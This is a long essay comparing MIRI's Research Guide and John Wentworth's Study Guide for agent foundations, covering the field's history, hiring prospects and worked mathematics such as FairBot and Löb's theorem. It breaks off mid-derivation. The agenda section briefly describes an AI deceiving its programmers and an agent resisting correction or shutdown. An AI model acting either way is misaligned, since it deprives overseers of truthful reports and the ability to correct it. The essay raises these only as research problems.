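# Studying mathematics for agent foundations: MIRI's Research Guide and John Wentworth's Study Guide

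## What agent foundations is and where the study is meant to lead

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment that looks for mathematical theories of how agents reason, decide, model the world and hold goals. AI alignment is the wider effort to make AI systems reliably pursue goals that are good for people. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others. The field developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small American nonprofit, and much of the discussion still happens on the public forum LessWrong rather than in journals.

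Newcomers to agent foundations have had two guides to what they should study. Nate Soares wrote "A Guide to MIRI's Research" (the Research Guide, from here on) for the institute in 2014 and 2015. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, posted his "Study Guide" on LessWrong in 2021 and recommended a much broader education in mathematics and science. Following either is a large commitment, and whether it is worthwhile depends partly on what the research is for and on who still takes people on to do it.

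### Why MIRI wanted the theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the fullest early statement of the programme in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. They call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. They add that a working system that only seems to fit this definition is not enough, because its builders also need a formal understanding of why they are justified in trusting it.

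Their case starts from an experiment that Bird and Layzell described in 2002. A genetic algorithm, a program that breeds and selects candidate designs, was supposed to make an oscillator. Instead, it turned the circuit board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm could not have found this trick in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. A system cleverer than its designers would find many more such tricks, so good behaviour in tests, even extensive ones, is weak evidence of how it will behave outside them.

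According to Soares and Fallenstein, knowing exactly what problem the system should solve and why this particular system solves it would be more informative. Nobody can explain why the system works until somebody has built it, but work on stating the problem can begin earlier. They illustrate this with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play the game, because the position on the board doesn't dictate the next move. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution that lays out every line of play as a branching tree and works backwards from the ends. The full tree is far too large to build, but without the idea of it, confidence in any practical shortcut would be hard to justify. MIRI hoped to provide a similar idealised solution for general intelligence.

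Soares and Fallenstein concede that application came before theory in many fields, and they limit their claim to cases where mistakes can kill people. They also argue against leaving the theory to future AI, because a machine with reasons to deceive its programmers is a poor choice to design machines that do not deceive.

This is a decent argument for having some theory first, but a weaker one for the topics they chose, since it doesn't show that those topics are as basic to intelligence as trees and backtracking are to a chess program. They also chose partly on practical grounds, wanting problems that they could start on at once and that few others were studying. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because an active community already worked on it.

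### The problems

The agenda covers six topics, which come down to these questions:

- **World-models:** how can an agent learn about a world that contains the agent itself?
- **Decision theory:** by what procedure would an ideal agent choose among its options?
- **Logical uncertainty:** how confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical claim that it has not had time to prove or refute?
- **Vingean reflection:** how can an agent reason reliably about a successor smarter than itself?
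- **Corrigibility:** how can designers build an agent that lets them correct it or switch it off, when most goals give it a reason to resist?
- **Value learning:** how can a system learn what people value, when nobody can write that down in full?

According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, the term originally covered all of MIRI's work, including corrigibility and value learning, but some people may now use it only for the first four topics on the list.

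The problem of world-models is a fair example of the style. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described an agent that receives one bit per turn from an unknown environment and must predict the next. The environment can be any computable one. Simpler environments start with more weight (in the usual version, a program n bits long gets a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ), and the agent's score is the accuracy of its predictions. Solomonoff thus defined which environments are possible, how likely each is before any evidence comes in, and what counts as doing well.

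He got those answers by putting the agent outside the world, connected to it only by a stream of bits. A real machine is part of the world, so only environments that contain the agent are possible. Soares and Fallenstein had no formal account of which environments those are, or of what a preference for simplicity should mean among them. Goals are also hard to specify. Suppose the agent is to produce as much diamond as possible, with "diamond" defined by its atomic structure. The agent's model of the world is a computer program, and it is unclear which parts of the program represent atoms. If the program models quantum physics, the atoms in the definition have no obvious counterpart. These questions draw on computability, logic and probability theory, which is why a reading list for MIRI looked so unlike one for machine learning.

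### A field without a settled syllabus

People in agent foundations often call the field preparadigmatic, meaning that its researchers have not agreed on the central questions, the methods or the standards of success. According to a reply to the LessWrong essay *Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research*, this means that nobody knows which skills or knowledge students should train, and anyone who simply picked some would probably choose wrongly. There is no doctorate in the subject because nobody could say what the degree should cover. Beginners also can't rely on the judgement of established researchers, since most of them think that most of the others "are going about it all wrong". MIRI's internships and workshops had produced few new theorists.

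The reply goes further and treats the lack of a path as useful, because people who cannot find their own way would not be suited to the work. The essay's writer only partly agreed, because the obstacles also select for people who have savings or happen to live near San Francisco. Philosophy has the same trouble, and copes by having students read many incompatible views in the hope that something inspires them. Another commenter pointed out that academics already work on several of the field's tools, including Solomonoff induction, causal inference and decision theory. That seems right, and it narrows the problem. Students have plenty to learn, but nobody can assure them that a given part of it will matter.

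The Research Guide leans towards listing the mathematics that earlier researchers happened to use, while the Study Guide leans towards recommending broad study in the hope that some of it will be useful.

Readers can also choose the order in which they study. They can learn the background subjects before attempting any research problem (prerequisite-first study), or start from a research problem and learn each subject when they need it (problem-first study, also called backchaining).

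### Where the path led, from 2013 to 2022

For a short time the path led to a job at MIRI. Soares was a Google engineer who studied mathematics for some months, attended a MIRI workshop and became a research fellow there in April 2014. In 2019 Issa Rice asked what would happen to someone with the same background who started that year. Rice could find no mathematician hired by MIRI since mid-2017, counting as a mathematician anyone there who had published in agent foundations. The workshops that had brought Soares in had lapsed. MIRI had also begun to keep its research private by default, which made the work hard for outsiders to follow and harder to add to. Since MIRI now had more money and more people wanted to enter AI safety, Rice guessed that MIRI wanted fewer mathematicians. Rice was an outsider relying on public pages, and offered these only as possible reasons.

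*Challenges with Breaking into MIRI-Style Research* complained a few years later that people who fail to get into agent foundations are left with knowledge that is "highly niche and unlikely to be used elsewhere". Someone who trains for machine-learning safety and does not get in can use much of the same knowledge in a well-paid industry job, or wait in such a job while building up a record. Forum posts on agent foundations also earn no credit outside the field. The essay says the most likely way in is to live on savings for three to twelve months. Its writer was pursuing the subject anyway because of comparative advantage, while still undecided about whether it was important.

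The complaint applies more to the field's own concepts than to the mathematics behind them. Ordinary employers don't want experts on Vingean reflection, but they do value probability and information theory, so a reader who spends the year on those subjects loses less if they never become a researcher.

### What MIRI does now

MIRI has since left the field almost entirely. According to its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024), it began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and turned to warning the public and to governance in 2023. It did so because alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster".

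MIRI's June 2024 newsletter announced that Scott Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had sponsored the team, but both had grown pessimistic about significant results arriving in time. MIRI's leaders considered but rejected giving the team a new focus or keeping it as a separate group under MIRI's legal umbrella. One reader objected in a comment that a pause in AI development, which MIRI was calling for, is only worth having if somebody uses the time. A MIRI staff member replied that the leadership had too little hope in agent foundations in particular to keep funding it, though the staff member still thought it good that the work existed.

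Abram Demski, one of those who left, put it more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), where he wrote that MIRI had "eliminated" the team and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. He had no grant yet and had opened a Patreon page so that readers could pay him directly. He still planned to work on agent foundations, mainly on the question of when one intelligence can trust another, including a modified version of itself.

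By December 2025 MIRI had a communications team of about seven, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and a governance team that works out how governments could halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI (2025) mentions "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research" near the end of its description of the institute. Lack of money does not explain why the amount is small. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled the reserves. The jobs MIRI advertised for its 2026 communications team were to spread its views to as many people as possible. MIRI no longer offers the post that the Research Guide prepares readers for.

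### Who still takes people

The nearest thing to a successor is Dovetail, a small agent foundations group that works remotely. Its 2026 fellowship paid £30 an hour for ten weeks, with a grant from the Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder. It was open only to UK residents, and applications closed in May. Dovetail (2026) wanted people who were ready to begin research at the level of graduate mathematics, whether undergraduates or postdocs. It listed no other knowledge as essential because "no one is an expert in agent foundations". The work is purely mathematical and draws on dynamical systems, probability, information theory and measure theory. New people seem to need about six of the ten weeks to learn enough of the field's concepts to see how they apply to the problems.

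Dovetail's first fellowship was very small. According to *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, 14 people applied and three were accepted, joining one person from an earlier project, on a grant of $60,000. Some applicants were turned away because they knew too little mathematics, some because they knew too much for the group's leader to help them, and some because they were clearly applying to every AI program. After three months the group had produced explanatory posts and a couple of small original results, but no papers.

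AFFINE is a newer venture that teaches people rather than employing them. It ran a free, month-long seminar near Prague in April and May 2026, and especially sought newcomers in its call for applications, *Apply to Seminar to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*. Thirty people attended. The mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who runs her own mathematical alignment programme and also took applicants through the 2026 summer fellowship of PIBBSS, another research training scheme.

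The organisers' retrospective, *AFFINE* (2026), still calls the field pre-paradigmatic. It says AI models have become very good at well-specified technical mathematics, and Demski reports that with Claude 4.8 he can "just keep going and keep making progress". The organisers expect a shortage of people who can find the right question before anyone has a formalism for it. If they are right, skill at proving a given theorem is losing value faster than skill at deciding which theorems are worth proving. Both study guides were written before this change.

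People willing to work beyond agent foundations have more places to apply for. Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, opened three extra fellowship cohorts in London and the San Francisco Bay Area for the last months of 2026. Iliad (2026) describes them as mentored and fully funded, with the last deadline on 19 October. According to Iliad's *Announcement*, its month-long introductory course covers agent foundations, learning theory, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained models) and other subjects. Iliad mainly looks for mathematical expertise, typically from a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science, so a self-taught reader of either guide would need to show it another way.

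All of these application rounds have closed. AFFINE scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and hopes to add a longer fellowship. When it announced these plans, it was still raising money for both, and its three organisers were asking donors to cover two months' pay at the minimum wage.

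## What MIRI's Research Guide assigns, and how to work through it

MIRI's first reading list was much longer than the Research Guide. In *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* ("Friendliness" was MIRI's word for alignment at the time), Helm (2013) picked 22 subjects with the help of MIRI interns and listed university courses and textbooks for them. Helm chose subjects that might be useful, a standard that almost any subject meets. Some, such as linear algebra, are useful almost everywhere in mathematics. Others reflected Helm's expectations about the first advanced AIs. Helm recommended functional programming because a computer can check code written in that style for errors, and parallel computing because early AIs would probably need all the processing power they could get. Helm included quantum computing because the universe runs on quantum physics, which determines what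 a machine can compute efficiently.

Soares had studied from this list before writing its replacement, the Research Guide, which MIRI (2014) announced that November. He told LessWrong readers that he had used a narrower test for the guide, including only what people directly needed to understand MIRI's active research.

Under that test, Soares dropped functional programming, algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. *Computability and Logic*, by George Boolos and colleagues, replaced three textbooks by Mendelson, Sipser and Cutland. E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory* and Koller and Friedman's book on graphical models replaced two other probability texts. Soares at first kept two chapters of Chang and Keisler's *Model Theory*, then decided that the book was "unnecessarily brutal" for the purpose and that Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction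 to Logic* was enough. He also added papers on each research topic and game theory, which one reader had noticed was missing from the 2013 list.

### The order of work

Soares, in *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, addresses students and professionals from other fields. Experienced mathematicians and AI researchers can skip the textbooks and start with MIRI's papers. Everyone else goes through four stages:

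1. Learn the basics of computation, logic and probability, in any order.
2. Choose one research topic that seems interesting.
3. Read that topic's papers, in roughly the order given.
4. Find an open problem that people are discussing online, try to solve it, and post the result.

Some topics require much more reading than others. When Soares wrote the guide, corrigibility was so new that a paper or two covered it. For logical uncertainty, the guide assigns more probability theory (chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of Feller's textbook) and then five papers. Vingean reflection requires a book on first-order logic and four papers. Decision theory starts with three textbooks, followed by Soares and Fallenstein's overview, "Toward idealized decision theory", or some easier blog posts if the overview goes too fast. The next papers cover updateless decision theory, which MIRI favoured, and its failures. In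 some situations, the theory seems to reward an agent for being less intelligent, which gives the student a ready-made research problem.

Soares asks readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", but to skip what they already know, change topics if they get bored, and replace or leave out any textbook they dislike. The guide looks like a syllabus, and a conscientious student could easily spend years finishing it without attempting a research problem, but Soares meant it to help people find out where they could contribute.

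### The books

*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, a Goodreads list that one reader made from an older version of the guide, has 19 books. Someone who chooses decision theory needs about seven of them for the mathematics, and only parts of some of those.

| Subject | Book | Chapters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set theory | Halmos, *Naive Set Theory* | No selection | The language of most modern mathematics, including the other books here |
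| Computability and logic | Boolos and colleagues, *Computability and Logic* | 1–18 | What machines can and cannot do |
| Probability | Jaynes, *Probability Theory* | 1–4 | Reasoning under uncertainty, which every topic requires |
| Graphical models | Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* | 1–5 | Drawing conclusions from a probabilistic model of the world |
| Decision theory | Peterson, *An Introduction to Decision Theory* | No selection | A broad survey of theories of rational choice |
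| Game theory | Tadelis, *Game Theory* | No selection | Situations with several agents |
| Provability logic | Boolos, *The Logic of Provability* | 1–5, and 6–9 for enthusiasts | Agents that act on what they can prove about each other |

Pearl's book replaced Koller and Friedman's some time after 2015. Soares had heard good things about Tadelis but had not read it. He also wants readers to know the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, and he thinks the Wikipedia article is enough for that. The theorem shows that if an agent's preferences obey a few consistency rules, the agent acts as if it were maximising the expected value of some numerical score, called its utility function.

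Set theory comes first in the guide, but it is probably the easiest of these subjects to cut short. In his earlier *Book Review* of Halmos's *Naive Set Theory*, Soares made a "wild guess" that logic, model theory and provability were more important for AI research. In another *Book Review*, David, who was working through the guide, liked Halmos's book but found it too terse as an introduction to set theory. Soares warmly praised *Computability and Logic* in his *Book Review* of it, but said he had not found it very useful himself.

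After the research topics, the guide lists optional mathematics, including topology, category theory, type theory and linear algebra. Soares says readers can understand MIRI's research without any of it, though all of it may help them do new research.

### What the logic is for: two programs that cooperate

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), one of the decision theory papers, shows what a student gets from the two books by Boolos. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The paper studies a version in which the players are computer programs that play once and can read each other's source code.

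Earlier researchers had described a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No opponent can exploit it, but two versions with trivial differences in their code will defect against each other. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both programs do this, neither finishes.

FairBot instead cooperates if and only if Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, proves that its opponent cooperates with it. PA can prove things about programs because logicians can encode statements about programs as statements about numbers.

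When FairBot plays another FairBot, each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent with that. Löb's theorem decides between them. Write □P for the statement "PA proves P". The theorem says:

**If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.**

In words, Löb's theorem states that if PA can prove that P holds whenever P is provable in PA, then PA can prove P. So PA can prove □P → P only for statements it can prove anyway. This is surprising because asserting □P → P for every P only amounts to saying that PA's proofs are reliable.

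Now take two FairBots. Let A be "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B be "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". The argument has five steps:

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because that is how the two programs work.
2. So PA proves that if □A and □B both hold, then A and B both hold.
3. PA also proves that □(A and B) implies both □A and □B, since anyone who has proved "A and B" can prove each half.
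4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each program therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates too. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove this.

The outcome depends on which action requires a proof. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, both would defect. The argument is the same five steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

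Löb's theorem has a short proof that uses a sentence that refers to itself. *Computability and Logic* teaches the diagonal lemma, the tool for writing such sentences. Let S be a sentence equivalent to □S → P, which roughly means "if PA proves this sentence, then P". Suppose that PA proves S. Then it proves □S → P. It can also verify its own proof of S, so it proves □S, and hence P. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □S → □P. The theorem assumes that PA proves □P → P, so PA also proves □S → P. This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S and, by the argument above, P.

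DefectBot is a program that always defects. FairBot searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA proves only true statements, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects. Löb's theorem doesn't lead FairBot to cooperate here, because DefectBot's choice does not depend on any proof and so nothing like step 1 holds. Under the same assumption, FairBot is safe against every other opponent, because it cooperates only after proving that the opponent will.

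FairBot's weakness is that it cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, when it could gain by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a stronger system, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. The extra axiom is needed because, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA would have to prove that it contains no proof of a certain falsehood. That amounts to proving its own consistency, which Gödel showed PA cannot do if it is consistent. With the extra axiom, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against the unconditional cooperator.

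This result makes reading two logic books worthwhile. It holds for FairBots written in different programming languages, and for versions that search only through proofs up to some large enough length. It is still far from any practical AI, since the programs must see each other's code and may have to search through a vast number of proofs. Barasz and colleagues also ran into several obstacles when they tried to define the best possible agent of this kind. The argument doesn't use probability, so a reader who finds the result exciting could study logic first and leave Jaynes for later.

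### The missing AI textbook

The version of the guide that Soares posted on LessWrong in 2014 included no AI textbook. Soares told a reader that knowing what current AI could do was nice but had little relevance to MIRI's open problems. This annoyed a commenter who was trying to build a general AI at home in spare time. The commenter argued that all real AI programs rely on simplifications, and that a theory of safe AI is useless if those simplifications break its security assumptions. Theorists therefore need to know what practitioners do, the commenter concluded, and should at least read the standard textbook, Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

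Soares replied with the example of Shannon's account of perfect chess, which MIRI also used to justify its agenda. Shannon needed computer science and ingenuity to write it, but not the rules of thumb in the chess programs of 1950. Practical knowledge became essential later, during the long effort to build the machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Soares thought MIRI was still at Shannon's stage because nobody could yet formally define a "friendly" system.

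The critic answered with a lesson about search from the textbook. If every step offers b options and the goal is k steps away, searching forwards takes about bᵏ steps, whereas searching from both ends and meeting in the middle takes about 2bᵏᐟ². With ten options per step and a goal six steps away, that is about a million steps compared with two thousand. The critic argued that researchers should likewise work both from theory towards buildable designs and from buildable designs back towards theory.

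Kaj Sotala, another commenter, had some sympathy with both sides but saw a gap in the chess analogy. Shannon did know that chess has two players who take turns moving pieces on a board. If he had looked for a method for winning any game, including football and tag, he would probably have found nothing useful. Similarly, MIRI could spend years defining friendliness for agents that maximise expected utility, and practical AI research might meanwhile show that this was the wrong way to think about decisions. Soares agreed that theorists needed some basic facts, but thought computation and logic supplied them. He compared modern AI techniques to the assembly languages of the 1950s, which Shannon could safely ignore. He added that MIRI had only three full-time researchers and couldn't try every approach.

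Sotala's point has held up best. Companies went on to build general-purpose AI by training large neural networks, without an idealised design to work from, and nobody can tell what a network's goals are by reading its code. These facts are basic to the alignment problem, and the 2014 guide would not have taught them. Russell and Norvig wouldn't have helped much either, since the edition of the time had only a short section on neural networks. Helm's sprawling old list did include machine learning, and it ended by suggesting that readers look into deep learning.

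The critic also thought dangerous AI might be only 5 to 20 years away. Soares's estimates for general AI ran from 5 to 150 years, with an average of about 50. Twelve years on, with AI already doing research-level mathematics, the critic's range looks much more accurate than Soares's average. But Soares was right that practical knowledge would not produce a definition of safety. Developers now know a great deal about building capable systems but still have no formal account of what would make one safe.

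MIRI made some concessions. It soon added Russell and Norvig's book near the bottom of the guide, and the basics now include a section on AI. According to a note from September 2016, MIRI also has a machine-learning agenda, which the guide doesn't cover. Soares now also recommends Andrew Ng's online course, *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, and Wasserman's *All of Statistics*. These additions are sensible, but the research sections are largely unchanged.

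### How far the guide is still useful

The textbooks have aged well because the mathematics in them hasn't changed, but the research papers have aged badly. For example, the guide still says that no formal theory of logical uncertainty exists, and its reading list omits logical induction, a major advance that MIRI researchers published in 2016. The guide's advice on joining MIRI is also obsolete.

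In March 2019, MIRI added a notice that the guide had been only lightly updated since 2015. It advised software engineers to apply for its workshops and jobs, and everyone else to read newer introductions. For agent foundations, it recommended *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of what goes wrong when a theory treats an agent as separate from its environment. By June 2022, MIRI was hiring fewer people and had stopped running those workshops. That month it added a notice recommending, among other things, a post by Wentworth on how to get into independent research.

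The 2019 notice also suggests a set of problems. Garrabrant (2018), in *Fixed Point Exercises*, reports that introductory classes in every branch of mathematics have been helpful, and later classes much less so. Garrabrant's other advice is to learn enough to understand all fixed point theorems. A fixed point of a function f is an input x for which f(x) = x. *Fixed Point Discussion* sorts the theorems into three kinds:

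- **Topological:** a continuous function from the interval between 0 and 1 to itself must have a fixed point, though the theorem does not say where.
- **Iterative:** some functions lead to their fixed point if one applies them repeatedly. Halving a number and adding 1, over and over, gets ever closer to 2.
- **Diagonal:** these produce self-reference, as in the sentence S in the proof of Löb's theorem.

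The full sequence, *Fixed Points*, has about 30 exercises and some examples from agent foundations research. It lets readers try the subject with less work than the textbooks require. Readers should try the exercises before reading the discussion, which gives away the answers.

The right preparation seems to depend on whose research the student wants to join. In 2021 someone asked on LessWrong whether the Research Guide was still enough for the newer research associated with MIRI. Vanessa Kosoy answered with a different list for people interested in Kosoy's own programme. It included Goldreich on computational complexity, Durrett on probability, and two works on bandit problems, in which a learner must choose repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. The only book on both lists was *Understanding Machine Learning*. Kosoy left out set theory and logic.

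Garrabrant answered that he had read almost none of the books in the guide, despite having worked at MIRI since 2015, but believed that Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from many of them. Garrabrant still defended the reasoning behind the list. Someone who wants to understand minds from the ground up should start with mathematics, and in a preparadigmatic field it makes sense to study broadly and learn the foundations. Logic, probability, optimisation and algorithms perhaps deserve extra attention because they bear on how minds work.

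But Garrabrant warned against spending two years on all the mathematics and then asking MIRI for a job, and advised anyone with that plan to discuss it with someone at MIRI first. Garrabrant thought the people who should simply start learning were those who would still want to understand minds if MIRI switched to fighting global poverty the next day. MIRI has since switched to governance and public communication, so anyone who starts on the guide now needs a reason that doesn't depend on MIRI.

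## What Wentworth's Study Guide assigns, and how to choose from it

Wentworth's *Study Guide* (2021) is for students who hope to work on technical problems that nobody yet understands, especially agency and alignment. He warns that alignment researchers give wildly different advice on how to enter the field, usually matching the paths they took themselves, and his guide largely reflects his own path. He studied at Harvey Mudd, a selective American science and engineering college, and his theoretical research borrows mathematics from many fields to understand real-world agents. He thinks the guide is useful for people who want to do similar research. The evidence for the curriculum is therefore mostly one person's career, and nobody knows which parts of the curriculum he could have skipped.

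### Why study so widely

Wentworth made the underlying argument a few months earlier, in *Specializing in Problems We Don't Understand* (2021). Engineers basically understand bridges, so enough money and labour will reliably produce one. Nobody understands fusion power, cancer or neural networks that well. Specialists would already have solved these problems if their usual methods were enough, so the missing ideas probably have to come from other fields. Wentworth concludes that a person can specialise in poorly understood problems as a category by collecting tools that work in many fields.

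One commenter suggested another reason these problems are hard: experiments on them are very expensive or unethical. If so, learning more mathematics won't help much with cancer. This is less of a worry for agent foundations, where researchers are still trying to state the questions.

The guide draws four principles from the argument, the first of which is breadth over depth. The first encounter or two with a subject teaches students what questions it covers and what tools it has. They will forget the details but know what to look up. Further study of the same subject adds less and less.

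Students should also practise generalizing concepts, which few courses teach. Wentworth's example is a card game called Proset. Each card has dots of different colours, and players look for a group of cards in which every colour appears an even number of times. For example, three cards form such a group if one has red and blue dots, one has blue and green, and one has red and green. A program that plays the game can store the cards in a table with a column for each card and a row for each colour, using 1 if the card has that colour and 0 if not. It then has to find columns that add up to zero in every row, counting 1 + 1 as 0. A first course in linear algebra teaches a fast, routine way to solve this problem, which is called finding a nullspace, but recognizing the problem in a card game is harder.

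To practise noticing, Wentworth recommends keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new tool on one of them. His own list included fusion power, ageing, beating the financial markets, factoring large integers and genetically engineering a dragon. He chose most of his college courses because they seemed relevant to something on the list. When he first studied linear algebra, he used it to look for investments whose prices moved independently, then spent a long time trying to factor integers with it. He says such attempts taught him to see the nullspace in Proset.

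His third principle is to be able to model anything. Students who can't say, even in principle, how they would model some system should study a field that has good tools for it. An insight about agents might come from an analogy with almost any other system, and people who can model that system can turn the analogy into mathematics. The principle is also a reason to avoid subjects that seem very general but are rarely useful, which Wentworth thinks is true of much of higher mathematics.

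Finally, he recommends learning a large amount of material, and expects most alignment researchers to disagree. He traces his own main ideas about agency to a great many sources. He tells students to use textbooks and other universities' online lectures, work through the material before a course starts, sit in on courses without enrolling, and often skip prerequisites. He adds that this is bad advice for anyone already struggling with a normal course load.

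### The three tiers

The technical foundations are roughly what a demanding science college might require of every student. They start with school-level calculus, physics, chemistry, statistics and programming, and continue with data structures, linear algebra, mechanics, differential equations, multivariate calculus, convex optimization, Bayesian probability, microeconomics and writing proofs. Wentworth remembers that studying differential equations took him from being able to model only a few isolated things to being able to model all but a few.

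One of his strongest recommendations is Stephen Boyd's lectures on convex optimization, which deals with problems where a solution is the best overall if no small change can improve it. Wentworth expects the subject to become as standard over the next fifty years as linear algebra, which became a standard American college course only in the 1950s and 1960s.

The second tier is an imaginary degree in agency and alignment. It covers these subjects:

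- **Probability and information:** Jaynes's *Probability Theory*, at least chapters 1–4 and 20, along with information theory, causal models and statistical mechanics. Wentworth says that not taking statistical mechanics was probably his biggest mistake in choosing undergraduate courses.
- **Computing:** introductory AI, algorithms, numerical methods and machine learning. Students should build learning systems from scratch, because courses that treat them as black boxes are "basically useless" for theory.
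- **Self-reference:** *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's playful book about minds and formal systems, which Wentworth wants students to read from cover to cover.
- **Agents and other complex systems:** biology, economics, game theory, control theory and the mathematics of chaos. Chaos is central to Wentworth's own research on abstraction, which asks what information about a system still matters far away from it.

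Wentworth knows of no substitute for Jaynes or Hofstadter, and no good substitute for Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*, which covers threats and bargaining. He also suggests reading the Sequences, Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning.

The third tier is for people who want to work on poorly understood problems in general. It includes complex analysis, quantum mechanics, electronics, robotics, computer graphics, fluid mechanics and mathematical finance. Wentworth considers these subjects less useful for alignment, and has found little use for complex analysis himself.

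Nobody needs to study all of this. Wentworth calls the list "a sum, not a logical-and", meaning that each subject adds some ideas and finishing the whole list brings no special benefit. He studied most of the subjects because they were relevant to a problem that interested him, and he thinks people learn best when they already have a use in mind. A reader can therefore look at their own list of hard problems and choose a subject that would help with several of them.

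### Why biology and economics count as evidence

MIRI's early papers relied heavily on thought experiments. Wentworth also wants to study agents that exist, and biology has plenty that nobody designed. In his *Book Review* of Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology: Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, he says the book was a major reason he came to think it was worth looking for principles in them. He used to think this was hopeless, because evolution could produce systems as tangled as the accidental radio in Bird and Layzell's experiment.

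Alon examined a part of the network that *E. coli* uses to switch genes on and off, one with 424 nodes and 519 connections. A random network of that size would have about one node that regulates itself, but the real one has 40. A three-node pattern in which X affects Z both directly and through Y appears 42 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

Alon's explanation is that few designs keep working when the chemistry is noisy. For example, if a cell had 20% more receptors than average, a simple detector would register a signal 20% too strong. In the circuits Alon describes, the receptors switch the cell's internal signal both on and off, so their number cancels out.

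This is good evidence that evolved systems have structure people can understand. It doesn't show that bacteria have goals in any useful sense, and Wentworth treats that question as open. As a starting problem, he suggests calculating an *E. coli* cell's world model and preferences from a complete chemical description of the cell.

Economics provides mathematics as well as examples, and Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve something like markets. In *What's A “Market”?*, he calls any set of subsystems a market if they have together reached a Pareto optimum, a state in which no goal can be served better without serving another worse. The subsystems must then all trade off one good against another at the same rate, and these shared rates are the prices. If two subsystems had different rates, some adjustment between them would be an improvement.

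Commenters objected that markets require voluntary exchange. Wentworth replied that a central planner who reached a Pareto optimum would have implicit prices too.

Wentworth applies this idea of price to biology and machine learning. He describes insulin as an inverse price for glucose, because when insulin is low, glucose is "expensive" and many cells use less of it. In *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, he compares a supply chain with backpropagation, the calculation used to adjust a neural network during training. Suppose a company moulds plastic into food containers. At equilibrium, a little more plastic is worth whatever the extra containers would sell for, so the price of plastic is the price of a container times the number of extra containers per unit of plastic. The plastic maker values its own raw material in the same way, and so on back to natural gas. Backpropagation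 also multiplies rates together, working backwards through the network.

The comparison is exact only at equilibrium. One commenter pointed out that real markets often fail to reach a Pareto optimum, so anyone who applies this mathematics to a cell or a neural network has to show that the system gets close to one.

### The N Economists Problem, with two economists

Wentworth suggests a hard way to learn the mathematics of markets, which is to take a course in convex optimization and then solve the N Economists Problem. In this problem, N economists each start with a basket of goods and a utility function, and the student must work out who has what once they finish trading. The economists are rational and face the same prices. They always want more of each good, but each extra unit adds less utility.

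Two traders and two goods are enough to show the method. Trader A arrives with one unit of good x and spends 1/4 of any income on x and 3/4 on y. Trader B arrives with one unit of y and spends half on each. People behave this way if their utilities are:

- **A:** ¼ ln x + ¾ ln y
- **B:** ½ ln x + ½ ln y

Only relative prices matter, so let y cost 1 and x cost p.

1. A's unit of x is worth p, so A's income is p. B's income is 1.
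2. A spends p/4 on x, which buys 1/4 of a unit. B spends 1/2 on x, which buys 1/(2p).
3. Only one unit of x exists, so 1/4 + 1/(2p) = 1. Therefore p = 2/3.
4. A spends the other 3/4 of an income of 2/3 on y, and gets 1/2 of a unit. B also gets 1/2 of y, along with 3/4 of x.

A ends with 1/4 of x and 1/2 of y, and B with 3/4 of x and 1/2 of y. To both traders, a small extra amount of x is now worth 2/3 of that amount of y, so no further trade can help them both.

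Now suppose a planner divides the same goods to maximise a weighted sum of the two utilities, with a weight of 2/3 for A and 1 for B. There is only one unit of each good, so the planner faces two constraints. Each constraint has a Lagrange multiplier, λ for x and μ for y, which measures how fast the maximum weighted sum would rise as the supply of that good increased.

At the best division, a little more x must add equally to the total whichever trader receives it. Since the derivative of ln x is 1/x, this means:

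**(2/3 × 1/4) / x_A = λ and (1 × 1/2) / x_B = λ**

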